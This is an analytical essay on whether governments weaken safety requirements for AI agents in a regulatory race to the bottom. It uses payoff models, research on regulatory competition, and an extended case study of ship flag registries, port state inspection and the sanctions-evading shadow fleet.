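# Do Jurisdictions Race to the Bottom on Safety Requirements for AI Agents?

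## What a race to the bottom requires, and which rules AI agents face

In a regulatory race to the bottom, jurisdictions loosen their rules in response to one another until each has weaker rules than it would choose if the others kept theirs. The idea comes from American company law. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, finds such complaints as early as 1904, when states were loosening their laws to attract corporate charters. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1933 that the states had run a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Lawyers and economists have since applied the idea to pollution limits, labour law, taxes and bank supervision, but they disagree about how often such races happen.

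Governments want the investment and jobs that AI firms bring. A government that expects to lose them to a more permissive neighbour has a reason to weaken its safety requirements for AI agents, or to adopt none. The usual remedy is harmonization, in which jurisdictions agree to apply the same rule or the same minimum. But a rule can also weaken without competition between governments, because a court strikes it down or a local industry lobbies successfully against it.

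### AI agents and their safety requirements

Nobody has settled what counts as an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Here, an AI agent means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, email or payment accounts. The US standards agency NIST gives examples in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), such as agents that work for hours unattended, write and debug code, manage calendars and shop.

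The provider of an AI agent is the business that develops it and puts it on the market, and a deployer is a business that uses it in its own operations. For example, a software company that sells a purchasing agent is a provider, and a retailer that uses the agent to order stock is a deployer.

A safety requirement is a binding duty on one of them, meant to prevent harm. Singapore's framework is guidance, so nothing in it is a requirement in this sense, though it is a good catalogue of what a legislature might make compulsory. The European Union's AI Act does create binding duties, for the systems it classes as high-risk. The main kinds, with an example of each:

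- Testing: before release, someone checks that the agent completes its tasks accurately, keeps to its policies and uses its tools properly, as IMDA recommends.
- Access limits: the deployer lets an agent read a customer database but gives it no means of changing the records.
- Human approval: a person must agree before the agent deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
- A means of stopping the agent: under *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.
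- Logging: under *Article 12*, high-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, a duty that starts in December 2027 at the earliest.
- Incident reporting: under *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone has died and within 2 if the infringement is widespread.

These duties differ considerably in cost, and so in how much a government could save a firm by dropping them. An automatic log is probably cheap. Human approval reduces the labour the agent saves, and IMDA itself calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. If jurisdictions do compete over agents, the expensive duties are the first place to look for it.

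### Home rules and market-access rules

A home rule applies to firms, ships or agents that are registered or based in a jurisdiction. A market-access rule applies to anyone who serves customers in the jurisdiction, wherever the seller is based.

If countries A and B each have only a home rule, a provider with customers in both can register in whichever country has the weaker rule and keep selling the same agent to the same people. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a weaker jurisdiction's rules apply, with little change in what the business does. If each country instead has a market-access rule, moving the registration achieves nothing, because the provider can escape A's rule only by giving up A's customers. The AI Act is largely a market-access rule, since under *Article 2* it applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the Union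 use their systems' output.

### Two states and ten units of business

A small worked example shows how much hangs on the difference. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Two states share AI business worth 10. If both are strict or both are lax, each gets 5. Under home rules, if only one is lax, it draws firms away from the other and gets 8, leaving the strict state with 2. Each lax state's agents also do damage worth 2 in each state, because an agent registered in one state works for customers in both.

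If both states are strict, each gets 5. If only A is lax, A gets 8 units of business minus 2 in damage, or 6, and B gets 2 minus 2, or 0. If both are lax, each has 5 units of business but suffers 4 in damage from the two sets of agents, so each ends with 1. State A therefore does better by being lax whether B is strict (6 against 5) or lax (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both go lax and get 1 each when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Radaelli's *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* describes the standard theory of the race to the bottom in those terms.

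If each state instead applies its rule to every agent sold to its residents, a state gains less from being lax, because firms that move there can sell lax agents only to its own residents. Suppose the split is now 6 to 4. The lax state also bears its own harm of 2, and the strict state bears none.

| Choices | Payoffs to A and B under home rules | Payoffs to A and B under market-access rules |
|---|---|---|
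| Both strict | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only A lax | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Both lax | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

With market-access rules, a state does better by being strict whatever its neighbour does, so no treaty is needed. If the neighbour is strict, the state's payoff is 5 for being strict and 4 for being lax. If the neighbour is lax, the payoffs are 4 and 3.

Market-access rules remove the incentive to be lax in this example because they reduce the business a state can win by it. Let *s* be the business a state wins by being laxer than its neighbour, and *h* the harm its lax agents do to its own residents. A state gains from laxity when *s* > *h*. Under home rules *s* is 3 and *h* is 2; under market-access rules *s* is 1 and *h* is still 2. Harm to the neighbour doesn't affect the choice, because the state that causes it doesn't bear it. Confining the harm to the lax state would therefore not remove the incentive.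 If business still split 8 to 2, a state would do better by being lax whether its neighbour was strict (6 to 5) or lax (3 to 2).

So a market-access rule prevents a race only to the extent that it shrinks the prize, and that depends on enforcement. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and firms, in which a firm can respond to a new rule by complying, evading it or leaving the market. If firms evade the rule, the government must choose between stepping up enforcement and tolerating the evasion. The table above assumes that everyone complies. If a provider in a lax state can serve the strict state's residents unnoticed, *s* climbs back towards 3. If providers leave the strict state, its residents lose the product, which the table also omits. That loss will be harder on residents of a small market than a large one, since fewer firms will adapt a product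 for a small market.

States may also choose lax rules because their officials underestimate the harm. Swire objects that economic models of this kind assume officials judge costs and benefits perfectly and instantly. Suppose officials in both states count the new business exactly but put the harm at 0.5 when it is really 2. Under market-access rules, they then expect lax rules to yield 5.5 rather than 5 if the other state is strict, and 4.5 rather than 4 if it is lax. Both states go lax, and each actually ends up with 3. Given how little anyone knows about the harm a new kind of agent will do, a race driven by this mistake seems at least as plausible as one among well-informed governments.

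Some choices are coordination games instead. Suppose the two states must each pick a format for agents' logs, and each gets 5 if the formats match and 3 if they do not. Once the formats match, neither state gains by switching alone, so an agreement more or less enforces itself, although the states may quarrel over whose format to use. Radaelli connects coordination games with the legal scholar Anthony Ogus's distinction between law that nearly everyone wants, such as contract law, and law that creates winners and losers. Protocols that let agents from different firms work together are mostly of the first kind, whereas a duty to pay for testing creates winners and losers. An agreement on a protocol is therefore very little evidence that governments could hold one another to a costly test.

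### How often the conditions hold

The home-rule game assumes that firms move when rules differ and that governments set their rules with those moves in mind. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labour regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and concludes that these two conditions rarely hold together. Much more often, political pressures inside each jurisdiction produce a patchwork of different rules. Where rules converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonization or imitation than a race.

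Lamoreaux recounts in *Antitrust Regulation* that the project grew out of an exchange at a 2008 conference. Congressman Barney Frank was describing how well businesses did by claiming that new rules would force them to move elsewhere. Lamoreaux asked whether he and his colleagues had any way of assessing whether such threats were real, and Frank replied that they needed scholars' guidance on this. The survey's result surprised the researchers, who also came to think that New Jersey's bid for corporate charters in 1889, the most cited example of a race, was "to say the least, overstated".

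Radaelli's earlier review of the evidence points the same way. It reports studies from several policy areas in which regulation was not a major factor in firms' choices, and quotes the economist Arik Levinson's conclusion that environmental "regulations do not matter to site choice". Labour costs, access to markets, an existing industrial base and local opposition to new plants mattered more. Multinationals often found it cheaper to run every site to the strictest standard they faced than to vary their methods by country. Governments did not race much either, even where conditions favoured it. Susanne Schmidt found minimal competition among national rules in her study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany, although the EU's principle of mutual recognition could encourage undercutting by obliging each member state to admit goods and services that comply with another member's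 rules.

Not everyone accepts that races to the bottom are rare. Radaelli also describes a research programme at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne that documented cases of competitive deregulation, and cases in which standards would have been higher without competition. Races to the bottom could still be rare despite these findings.

A lack of relocations would not by itself show that governments resist firms' threats to leave, because firms would have no need to move if governments always gave in. But if governments had widely given in, rules should have become similar and weak everywhere, and Carruthers and Lamoreaux found variety. A better reason for caution about their survey is that much of the evidence on location concerns factories, which are expensive to move. A provider of AI agents can change its registered address for very little, although its engineers and customers will mostly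 stay where they are. How far the old finding applies to AI agents therefore depends on whether a rule is triggered by where the provider is registered, where its engineers work or where its customers are.

### What else competition might produce

The oldest alternative is that competition among governments is good for everybody. In the economist Charles Tiebout's model, people choose among communities as they choose among shops, each community offers its own mix of taxes and services, and residents sort themselves accordingly. Variety is then a sign of health, and the pattern that Carruthers and Lamoreaux found resembles it. Richard Revesz has made a related argument about pollution: competition may well loosen a state's rules, but a state that accepts dirtier air in return for growth is giving its citizens what they want. Swire uses the case to separate two claims that "race to the bottom"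 runs together. One is that rules become laxer. The other is that people end up worse off. (Much of the argument over Delaware's company law is about the second.)

The efficient outcome requires conditions that are hard to meet. Radaelli lists conditions that include full mobility, good information about each jurisdiction and a wide choice of places to go, and finds them rare even in integrated markets. Swire adds that harm must not cross borders and that officials must faithfully serve their citizens' preferences. Cross-border harm alone rules out the efficient outcome in the home-rule game, where each lax state exports 2 units of damage. Harm from an AI agent that sends email and makes payments over the internet is also unlikely to stay within one jurisdiction.

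The political scientist David Vogel predicted the opposite, that competition can push rules up. When a large, rich market tightens its standards, exporters must meet them to keep selling there, and governments elsewhere may raise their own standards to protect that access. Producers who already bear the cost of a strict rule then have a reason to side with campaigners and impose the same cost on foreign rivals. The legal scholar Anu Bradford used the name Brussels Effect for a version that doesn't require a second government to act. Firms find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to build several, so they follow the EU's rule even in products they sell elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers.

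Radaelli judges that the evidence favours Vogel over the race to the bottom, but notes that Vogel never claimed a general law. Swire thinks Vogel's argument covers only a small subset of environmental rules. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect no Brussels Effect in the short to medium term, and point out that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe. They expect countries to insist on their own rules where they care most and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. Standardizing a charger costs little and doesn't make it worse, but an agent that has to stop for human approval is a worse product for customers who don't want the pause. Providers therefore have a strong incentive to switch off the approval step wherever the law allows.

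Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that American states often try to keep their laws similar, whereas both of those predictions assume that governments try to differ from one another. A legislature that copies an established law learns from other states' experience with it, and businesses like rules they already know. Compatible rules also become more useful as more states adopt them, and Congress is less likely to intervene when a state's laws are mainstream. Magnuson calls the resulting law mediocre but satisfactory, though a poor rule that many states have adopted can crowd out a better one that few have tried. The threat of intervention exists only where there is a higher government, so the argument should apply better to US states than to sovereign countries.

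Lastly, competition can keep rules lax without any jurisdiction loosening them. Swire's example is child labour in the early twentieth century. Northern industrial states had moral reasons to restrict it, but reform was slow because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. Federal minimum standards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941, settled the matter. In the home-rule game, this is the case where both states start with lax rules and neither wants to tighten them first. A researcher who looks only for repeals will conclude that there was no race. This form of the problem is the easiest to miss for AI agents, because few jurisdictions have written any binding rules specifically for them. The evidence would be bills that died in committee while opponents cited laxer rules in neighbouring states.

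### Four channels, and how to tell them apart

If two governments weaken their rules on AI agents within a year of each other, we can infer very little about why from the timing alone. *Local Policy Choice*, a survey of research on local governments published by the CESifo research network, lists several reasons why one government's policy may move with another's, including bidding for firms, spillovers from a neighbour's spending, and yardstick competition, in which voters judge their own government by what the one next door has done. For safety requirements, it helps to separate four channels.

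In the games above, firms move, or can credibly threaten to, and governments relax their rules to keep them. Evidence of this would have to show that firms' location responds to the rule and that officials changed the rule to keep firms from leaving. The effect should be stronger for firms that can move easily, and it should fade when the government replaces a home rule with a market-access rule. A threat to leave is poor evidence by itself, since a firm that doesn't intend to leave can also make one. *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, a Bank of England paper, includes this uncertainty in its model by assuming that each bank knows how easily it could move but the regulator does not.

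A government may loosen its rules because it fears that another country will develop better AI first, even if none of its own firms would move there. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Evidence of this kind of rivalry would be a government that cites a rival's capabilities to justify looser rules, and that loosens them after the rival's technical advances whether or not the rival has changed its own rules. A market-access rule does little to prevent this, because the governments are competing for a technological lead rather than for customers. Abiri argues that the lead is hardly worth having, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That may show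 that governments overrate the lead, but it does not show that rivalry has little effect on their rules, because they act on what they believe the lead is worth.

Pressure comes from a stronger government that wants a weaker one to change its rules and can punish it for refusing. Abiri describes the Trump administration as pressing allies to deregulate and threatening to withdraw from international AI agreements. Establishing pressure would require evidence of a demand, a threat attached to it (such as a tariff or the loss of military support), and a concession that fits the demand. The evidence would be much stronger if the weaker government restored the rule once the pressure lifted. Pressure does not require that any firm plan to move. In the relocation channel, by contrast, the other government may not know that its rules are having an effect.

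Imitation is the hardest to identify, because it can look like any of the others. A legislature copies a foreign law, or follows a foreign decision not to have one, because copying takes little effort or because the other government has a reputation for competence. Borrowed wording is good evidence of imitation, as is spread among places that do not compete for the same firms. Imitation can spread strict rules as easily as weak ones. A government that is merely copying should change the rule when it learns that it works badly, whereas a government in a race may keep the rule despite knowing this, because it is caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

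For all four, the test is whether the government would have weakened the rule even if the other government had held firm. If so, the cause is domestic. In real cases, domestic and foreign pressures can be hard to separate. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law. The text of that law was the same in Ireland as in every other member state. The companies' influence might have come from ordinary lobbying, or from Ireland's wish to keep the companies that had chosen it as their European base. Checking whether the regulator was as lenient with firms that could not have moved elsewhere would show which.

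## Shipping registries and inspection by ports

Merchant shipping is the closest real case to the home-rule game. Every merchant ship takes its nationality from the state where its owner chooses to register it, and on the high seas normally only that state can enforce rules on board. If a tanker registered in Liberia breaks up off France, France has to clean its beaches while Liberia keeps the registration fee. A lax registry therefore wins business (*s*) and bears hardly any of the harm (*h*), so in theory standards at sea should have collapsed. Yet the biggest registries that compete for ships now have respectable safety records, even though they never agreed to stop competing. Inspections by ports account for much of this.

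### Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands

An open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no other tie to the country, and critics call such registries "flags of convenience". A closed registry requires a tie through ownership or crew, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

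American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry in the 1920s, in a few cases so that passengers could drink during Prohibition. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, helped set up Liberia's registry in 1948. Both registries grew quickly after the Second World War. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) attributes their appeal to lower taxes and lighter regulation. The Marshall Islands opened a registry around 1990, run by the American company that then ran Liberia's. A country can enter this business without shipowners of its own or a large civil service, because a private firm can do nearly all the work.

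On 1 January 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. These were roughly 18, 14 and 13 percent of the world total of about 2.5 billion tons. Liberia's registry has grown especially fast since 2018, while Panama's has barely changed in a decade. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, which uses UNCTAD's figures, reports that the same three countries had only 16.2 percent of the world's vessels by number a year earlier, because their ships tend to be large.

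Open registries accept ships whose owners are based in other countries. Greek companies own more carrying capacity than those of any other country, 397 million tons, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German shipping institute. Estimates of how much of world shipping uses open registries vary, and there is no agreed list of which flags count as flags of convenience. ISL gives 55 percent for the ten largest open registries, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho gives more than 70 percent for flags of convenience as a whole.

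### What the registry earns and the owner saves

The US Federal Maritime Commission, which monitors shipping in American foreign trade, has opened an inquiry into these registries. Its *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience* (2025) describes how registries and shipowners both benefit. The registry collects fees and keeps more of them if it spends little on inspecting ships. The owner pays less tax, can hire cheaper crews and, under the laxest flags, can skimp on maintenance.

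These savings don't all depend on poor safety. A registry can offer low taxes and a free choice of crew while still requiring working lifeboats. Only the savings on maintenance and safety equipment depend on lax enforcement. If something makes those savings worthless to owners, registries can keep competing hard on tax and service without lowering safety. A provider of AI agents might likewise choose a jurisdiction for its taxes and not care about its testing rules.

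Changing flag is mostly paperwork, and the ship doesn't have to visit its new country. More than 80 ships left Panama's registry in April 2026 and another 150 in May, according to a congressional commission report described in The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships*. They left to escape a wave of inspections in Chinese ports, not Panama's own rules. A ship is far easier to move than a factory, so registries have good reason to believe an owner who threatens to leave.

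### What the law asks of a flag state

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for granting its nationality to ships, though there "must exist a genuine link" between ship and state (article 91). The state where a ship is registered, called the flag state, must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters (article 94).

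The convention does not define the genuine link. Open registries would not have survived a reading under which a ship is Liberian only if Liberians own most of it. The 1956 draft by the UN's International Law Commission made other states' duty to recognise a ship's nationality depend on the link, but a diplomatic conference removed that condition in 1958. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho traces the consequences to a 1999 case about a ship called the *Saiga*. Guinea argued that it need not recognise the ship as belonging to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that country had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the link exists to help flag states carry out their duties and gives other states no grounds for challenging a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report the facts to the flag state, but this does little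 if the flag state is deliberately lax.

Governments also tried to harmonize their rules. A 1986 UN convention set common standards for registering ships, covering ownership, management and accountability. It has never entered into force, because that required 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage between them, and only fifteen, including Liberia, had joined by March 2020.

Common safety standards were much easier to agree on. The main treaties on construction, equipment and pollution, SOLAS and MARPOL, apply to most of the world's merchant fleet, and the big open registries have signed them. So the registries were not competing mainly over the content of the rules. A lax registry could accept the same rules as everyone else and then fail to check whether its ships obeyed them.

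### How ports took over the checking

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, lost its steering, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. Several European governments had just agreed to check working conditions on visiting ships, and the public outcry pushed them to check safety and pollution too. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which committed each to inspecting a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports.

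Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the countries whose ports they enter, with power to detain or ban them. Because a ship in port is inside the country's territory, the country can legally set conditions for its stay, whatever flag the ship flies. Port states have good reason to use this power because if a ship is wrecked, the wreck is likely to be on their coast. A cloud provider or payment network might play a similar role for AI agents.

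SOLAS and MARPOL forbid their members to give "more favourable treatment" to the ships of non-members. Inspectors in members' ports therefore hold a ship to the treaty standard even if its flag state never accepted the treaty, so an owner can't avoid the standard there by registering in a country that didn't sign. This makes a home rule work very much like a market-access rule.

Inspectors cannot board every ship on every visit, so since 2011 the Paris authorities have chosen which ships to inspect by risk. They score each ship on its age and type, its flag, the company that manages it, the organisation that certified it and its own record. A high-risk ship can expect an inspection every five or six months, a standard ship every ten to twelve months and a low-risk ship every two to three years. If inspectors find serious defects, they detain the ship until the defects are repaired, and it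 earns nothing while it waits. The authorities ban a ship from every port in the region if it is repeatedly detained, leaves detention without permission or fails to go to the agreed repair yard.

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained ships in 688. They banned 19 ships. Fire safety was the largest category of deficiency, at about 17 percent.

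The authorities also publish White, Grey and Black Lists that rank flags by how often their ships are detained. These lists help determine which ships are inspected, since a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List and has evidence of an IMO audit. A careful owner therefore faces more inspections under a bad flag than under a good one. This gives owners a reason to leave lax registries, and registries a reason to turn away ships that worsen their detention record. Proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI borrow from shipping's practice of grading and auditing flag states.

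Port inspections could have started a second race, among ports. If Rotterdam inspected strictly and Antwerp didn't, some shipowners would prefer Antwerp. The memorandum deals with this by having neighbouring ports apply the same procedures and share their results, and its managers describe a "level playing field" as one of its aims. Ports are also less exposed to competition than registries are, because a cargo bound for Germany has to land somewhere near Germany, and the memorandum's 27 active member authorities now cover most of the European coast and Canada.

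### How the largest open registries rank

The three largest open registries are all on the current White List, which covers inspections from 2023 to 2025. The White List has 40 flags, the Grey List 19 and the Black List 10.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Position among 69 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 21st, White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | 24th, White |
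| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 29th, White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 36th, White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 61st, Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 67th, Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 69th, Black |

A place on the White List is less of an achievement than it sounds. The Paris authorities treat a detention rate of 7 percent as the dividing line and then test whether a flag is clearly below it. For a flag with *N* inspections, the most detentions it can have and still be White is

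*Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is 0.07 and *z* is 1.645, the value for 95 percent confidence. For Panama, *Np* is 5,731 × 0.07, or about 401. The square root is about 19.3, which multiplied by 1.645 gives 31.8. The limit is therefore about 369, and Panama had 338. But across all flags the detention rate for those three years was only about 4 percent. Panama got onto the White List with a rate nearly half as high again as the average. Liberia's was slightly worse than average and the Marshall Islands' was better.

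The exact ranks are less informative than they appear. The formula ranks a flag higher when more inspections make its low detention rate more certain, so a flag with thousands of inspections can outrank one with a lower detention rate and fewer inspections. This is why the Marshall Islands ranks above the United Kingdom. Poland and Canada had no detentions but rank 39th and 40th because inspectors saw so few of their ships. A flag's rank also depends on the types of ship it registers. In 2025, 6.8 percent of inspections of general cargo vessels led to detention, compared with 2.0 percent for container ships, so a flag with many old general cargo vessels will do badly even if it supervises them as well as possible. Inspectors also deliberately choose risky ships, so none of these rates describes a flag's whole fleet.

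Still, these qualifications can't explain a gap between 3 or 4 percent and 23 or 32 percent. A country can evidently run an open registry without tolerating bad ships. The ten flags on the Black List account for about 5 percent of inspections and 20 percent of detentions, and most of them are small registries.

Shipowners rate the big open registries even more highly. Their trade association, the International Chamber of Shipping, scores flags on 19 criteria, including inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five largest open registries has more than one negative mark. The association's members use these registries heavily, so I would put more weight on the port data.

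A small country can manage this by hiring good surveyors. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that a responsible registry can rely on a few offices in the main shipping centres, its power to strike off bad ships, and reputable classification societies, the private bodies that survey and certify ships. The Paris figures show how much the choice of surveyor matters. Over three years, inspectors blamed the Norwegian society DNV for defects behind 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, and the small bodies that the report groups as "other" for defects behind 35 detentions in 342 inspections.

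### Whether inspection caused the improvement

Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) argues that open registries raise their standards when others can exclude substandard ships from something owners want. Easy access to ports is one of the main examples. This explanation fits how the lists work, but it doesn't show how much the lists raise standards.

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used about 4,000 inspections by the Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001, and estimated that an inspection reduced the deficiencies reported at the ship's next inspection by 63 percent. This estimate may be too high, because if an owner scraps a ship after a bad inspection, or sends it to trade in other waters, the ship has no second inspection in Sweden and drops out of the comparison. The estimate also concerns individual ships, so it doesn't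 show whether registries changed their behaviour.

The Tokyo Memorandum, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris scheme, makes the bolder claim that it has proof inspection works. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* cites a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate. But better navigation equipment and newer designs have also made ships safer, and a correlation between two trends can't show how much of the improvement came from inspection.

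Recent Paris figures are less encouraging. The detention rate fell from 3.9 percent in 2016 to 2.9 percent in 2020, then rose to 4.3 percent in 2022 and was 4.2 percent in 2025. Paris MoU warns that this may indicate slipping standards, and has found no single type of defect that explains the rise. The rise could also mean that inspectors have become better at choosing which ships to board. The number of low-performing flags remains below its pre-pandemic level, so the rise doesn't look like a general return to lax registration.

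### The American inquiry and the Chinese inspections

The Federal Maritime Commission is more pessimistic. In its May 2025 order, it accuses some countries of a "race to the bottom" in which they cut the cost of registration so far that they cannot keep ships safe. It adds that the IMO cannot penalise countries that ignore its standards. Louis Sola, then the Commission's chairman, complained in *Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola on FMC Investigation* that unscrupulous owners seek refuge in registries with little concern for compliance. The Commission had received about 40 submissions by the time the comment period closed in August 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025).

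The order opens an inquiry, so it contains suspicions rather than findings, and its leading examples are weak. One is the *Dali*, the container ship that lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. The Commission describes it as registered in the Marshall Islands and flagged in Singapore, but Singapore is sixth on the Paris White List. Another is the *APL Qingdao*, which lost power near a New York bridge. It was flagged in Malta, which is 16th on the list. The order doesn't show that supervision by either flag state contributed to the failures. The accusation fits the Comoros or Cameroon much better than the registries whose ships carry most of the world's cargo.

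The Federal Maritime Commission can penalize ships for the actions of their flag state. In October 2026 it proposed charging every Spanish-flagged ship $200,000 per voyage because Spain had turned American ships away from its ports, according to MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026). The dispute did not concern the safety of Spanish ships. A port state can use its power over visiting ships equally well for purposes unrelated to safety.

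China's treatment of Panama in 2026 is a stronger example. After Panama's Supreme Court annulled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports at the Panama Canal, Chinese inspections of Panama-flagged ships rose from about 21 a month to 140 in May. The US congressional commission on US-China economic relations estimated that China inspected about 500 of these ships before the campaign ended in July, and called the campaign "economic coercion". China denied targeting Panama and cited collisions between Panama-flagged ships and fishing vessels. The timing of the increase supports the commission's account, as does the decline in inspections after the two governments held talks.

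Many owners responded by changing flag. Chinese owners were the largest group, and they were moving to the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands, according to the Lloyd's analysis cited in The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships*. Both flags rank above Panama on the Paris list. The owners wanted a flag that would get them in and out of port without trouble, and weren't looking for either higher or lower standards. That wish draws owners towards well-run registries when ports inspect honestly, but if a port state uses inspections to punish a government, a registry can lose ships however well it supervises them.

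### Ships that stay away from inspecting ports

Port inspectors have no power over a ship that never needs to enter their port. The shadow fleet consists largely of old tankers whose owners are hard to identify, which carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in defiance of sanctions. It grew quickly after Western governments capped the price of Russian crude at the end of 2022. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the fleet has about 600 tankers, or 17 percent of the world's total, and has been involved in more than 50 incidents.

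A tanker can load at a Russian port in the Baltic, pass through the Danish straits and the English Channel, and deliver its oil outside Europe without stopping at a port that would inspect it. Russia belonged to the Paris MoU until the other members suspended it in May 2022, so its ports no longer take part. The threat of a ban also has little effect on a ship that sanctions already keep out of European ports. The Paris MoU acknowledges that such ships pass along its members' coasts and fall outside its inspection system.

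They are also missing from the published lists, which leave out any flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years. This omission can be misleading, as in Gabon's case. In 2018 Gabon authorised Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to run its registry, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made the registry the world's fastest-growing by tonnage. Yet the Paris authorities inspected only two Gabonese ships in 2025, and Gabon is on none of their three lists.

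Pressure from stronger governments, one of the four channels, raised standards among the registries. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), describes how registries responded to pressure from the United States, the EU and Britain. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds from May 2025. The EU and Britain sanctioned Intershipping in July 2025, and shadow-fleet registrations in the Comoros and the Gambia collapsed within months of their peaks.

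Many of the ships that lost their registration falsely claimed another. Some flew a country's flag without that country's government knowing, and others bought certificates from fake registries. Operators of these registries build convincing websites and forge documents, and some have sold the nationality of countries that have no international registry, the IMO explains in *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO had identified 587 ships under false flags by November 2026, up from 529 in April. In April the IMO also adopted guidelines on how registries should check ships and owners, which should help honest registries, but forgers have no reason to follow them.

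A false flag has a serious drawback for the owner. It leaves the ship stateless, and under article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect this. An EU naval force used that power on 1 December 2026 to board the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, and confirmed that it had no nationality. European states had by then been detaining falsely flagged tankers for some time. CREA credits those detentions with reducing the number of shadow vessels under false flags from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. (The IMO's rising total covers ships in every trade, so the two counts don't conflict.)

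The owners next turned to Russia's own registry, which grew from 280 to 382 vessels between January 2025 and June 2026. Of the 107 ships that joined, 87 percent were already under sanctions. New registrations slowed to three in June, but another 86 shadow-fleet ships joined between July and early October, according to the Lloyd's List figures in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Now Sails Under Its Own Flag* (2026) reports that by September, Russian-flagged ships were delivering 36 percent of the shadow fleet's oil. Paris inspectors carried out only four inspections of Russian-flagged ships in 2025.

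Gabon and the Comoros behaved more or less as the theory of the race predicts, taking in ships that stricter registries had turned away. Russia, by contrast, wants to sell its oil and finance its war, and would presumably register these tankers even if every other registry were strict. Outside pressure could work on the small registries because the income from fees wasn't worth the trouble. It would probably work less well on Russia, which needs the ships to export its oil.

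The damage still falls on other countries. In March 2026 the *Arctic Metagaz*, a Russian-flagged gas carrier, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for over a month. Russia did not launch a salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

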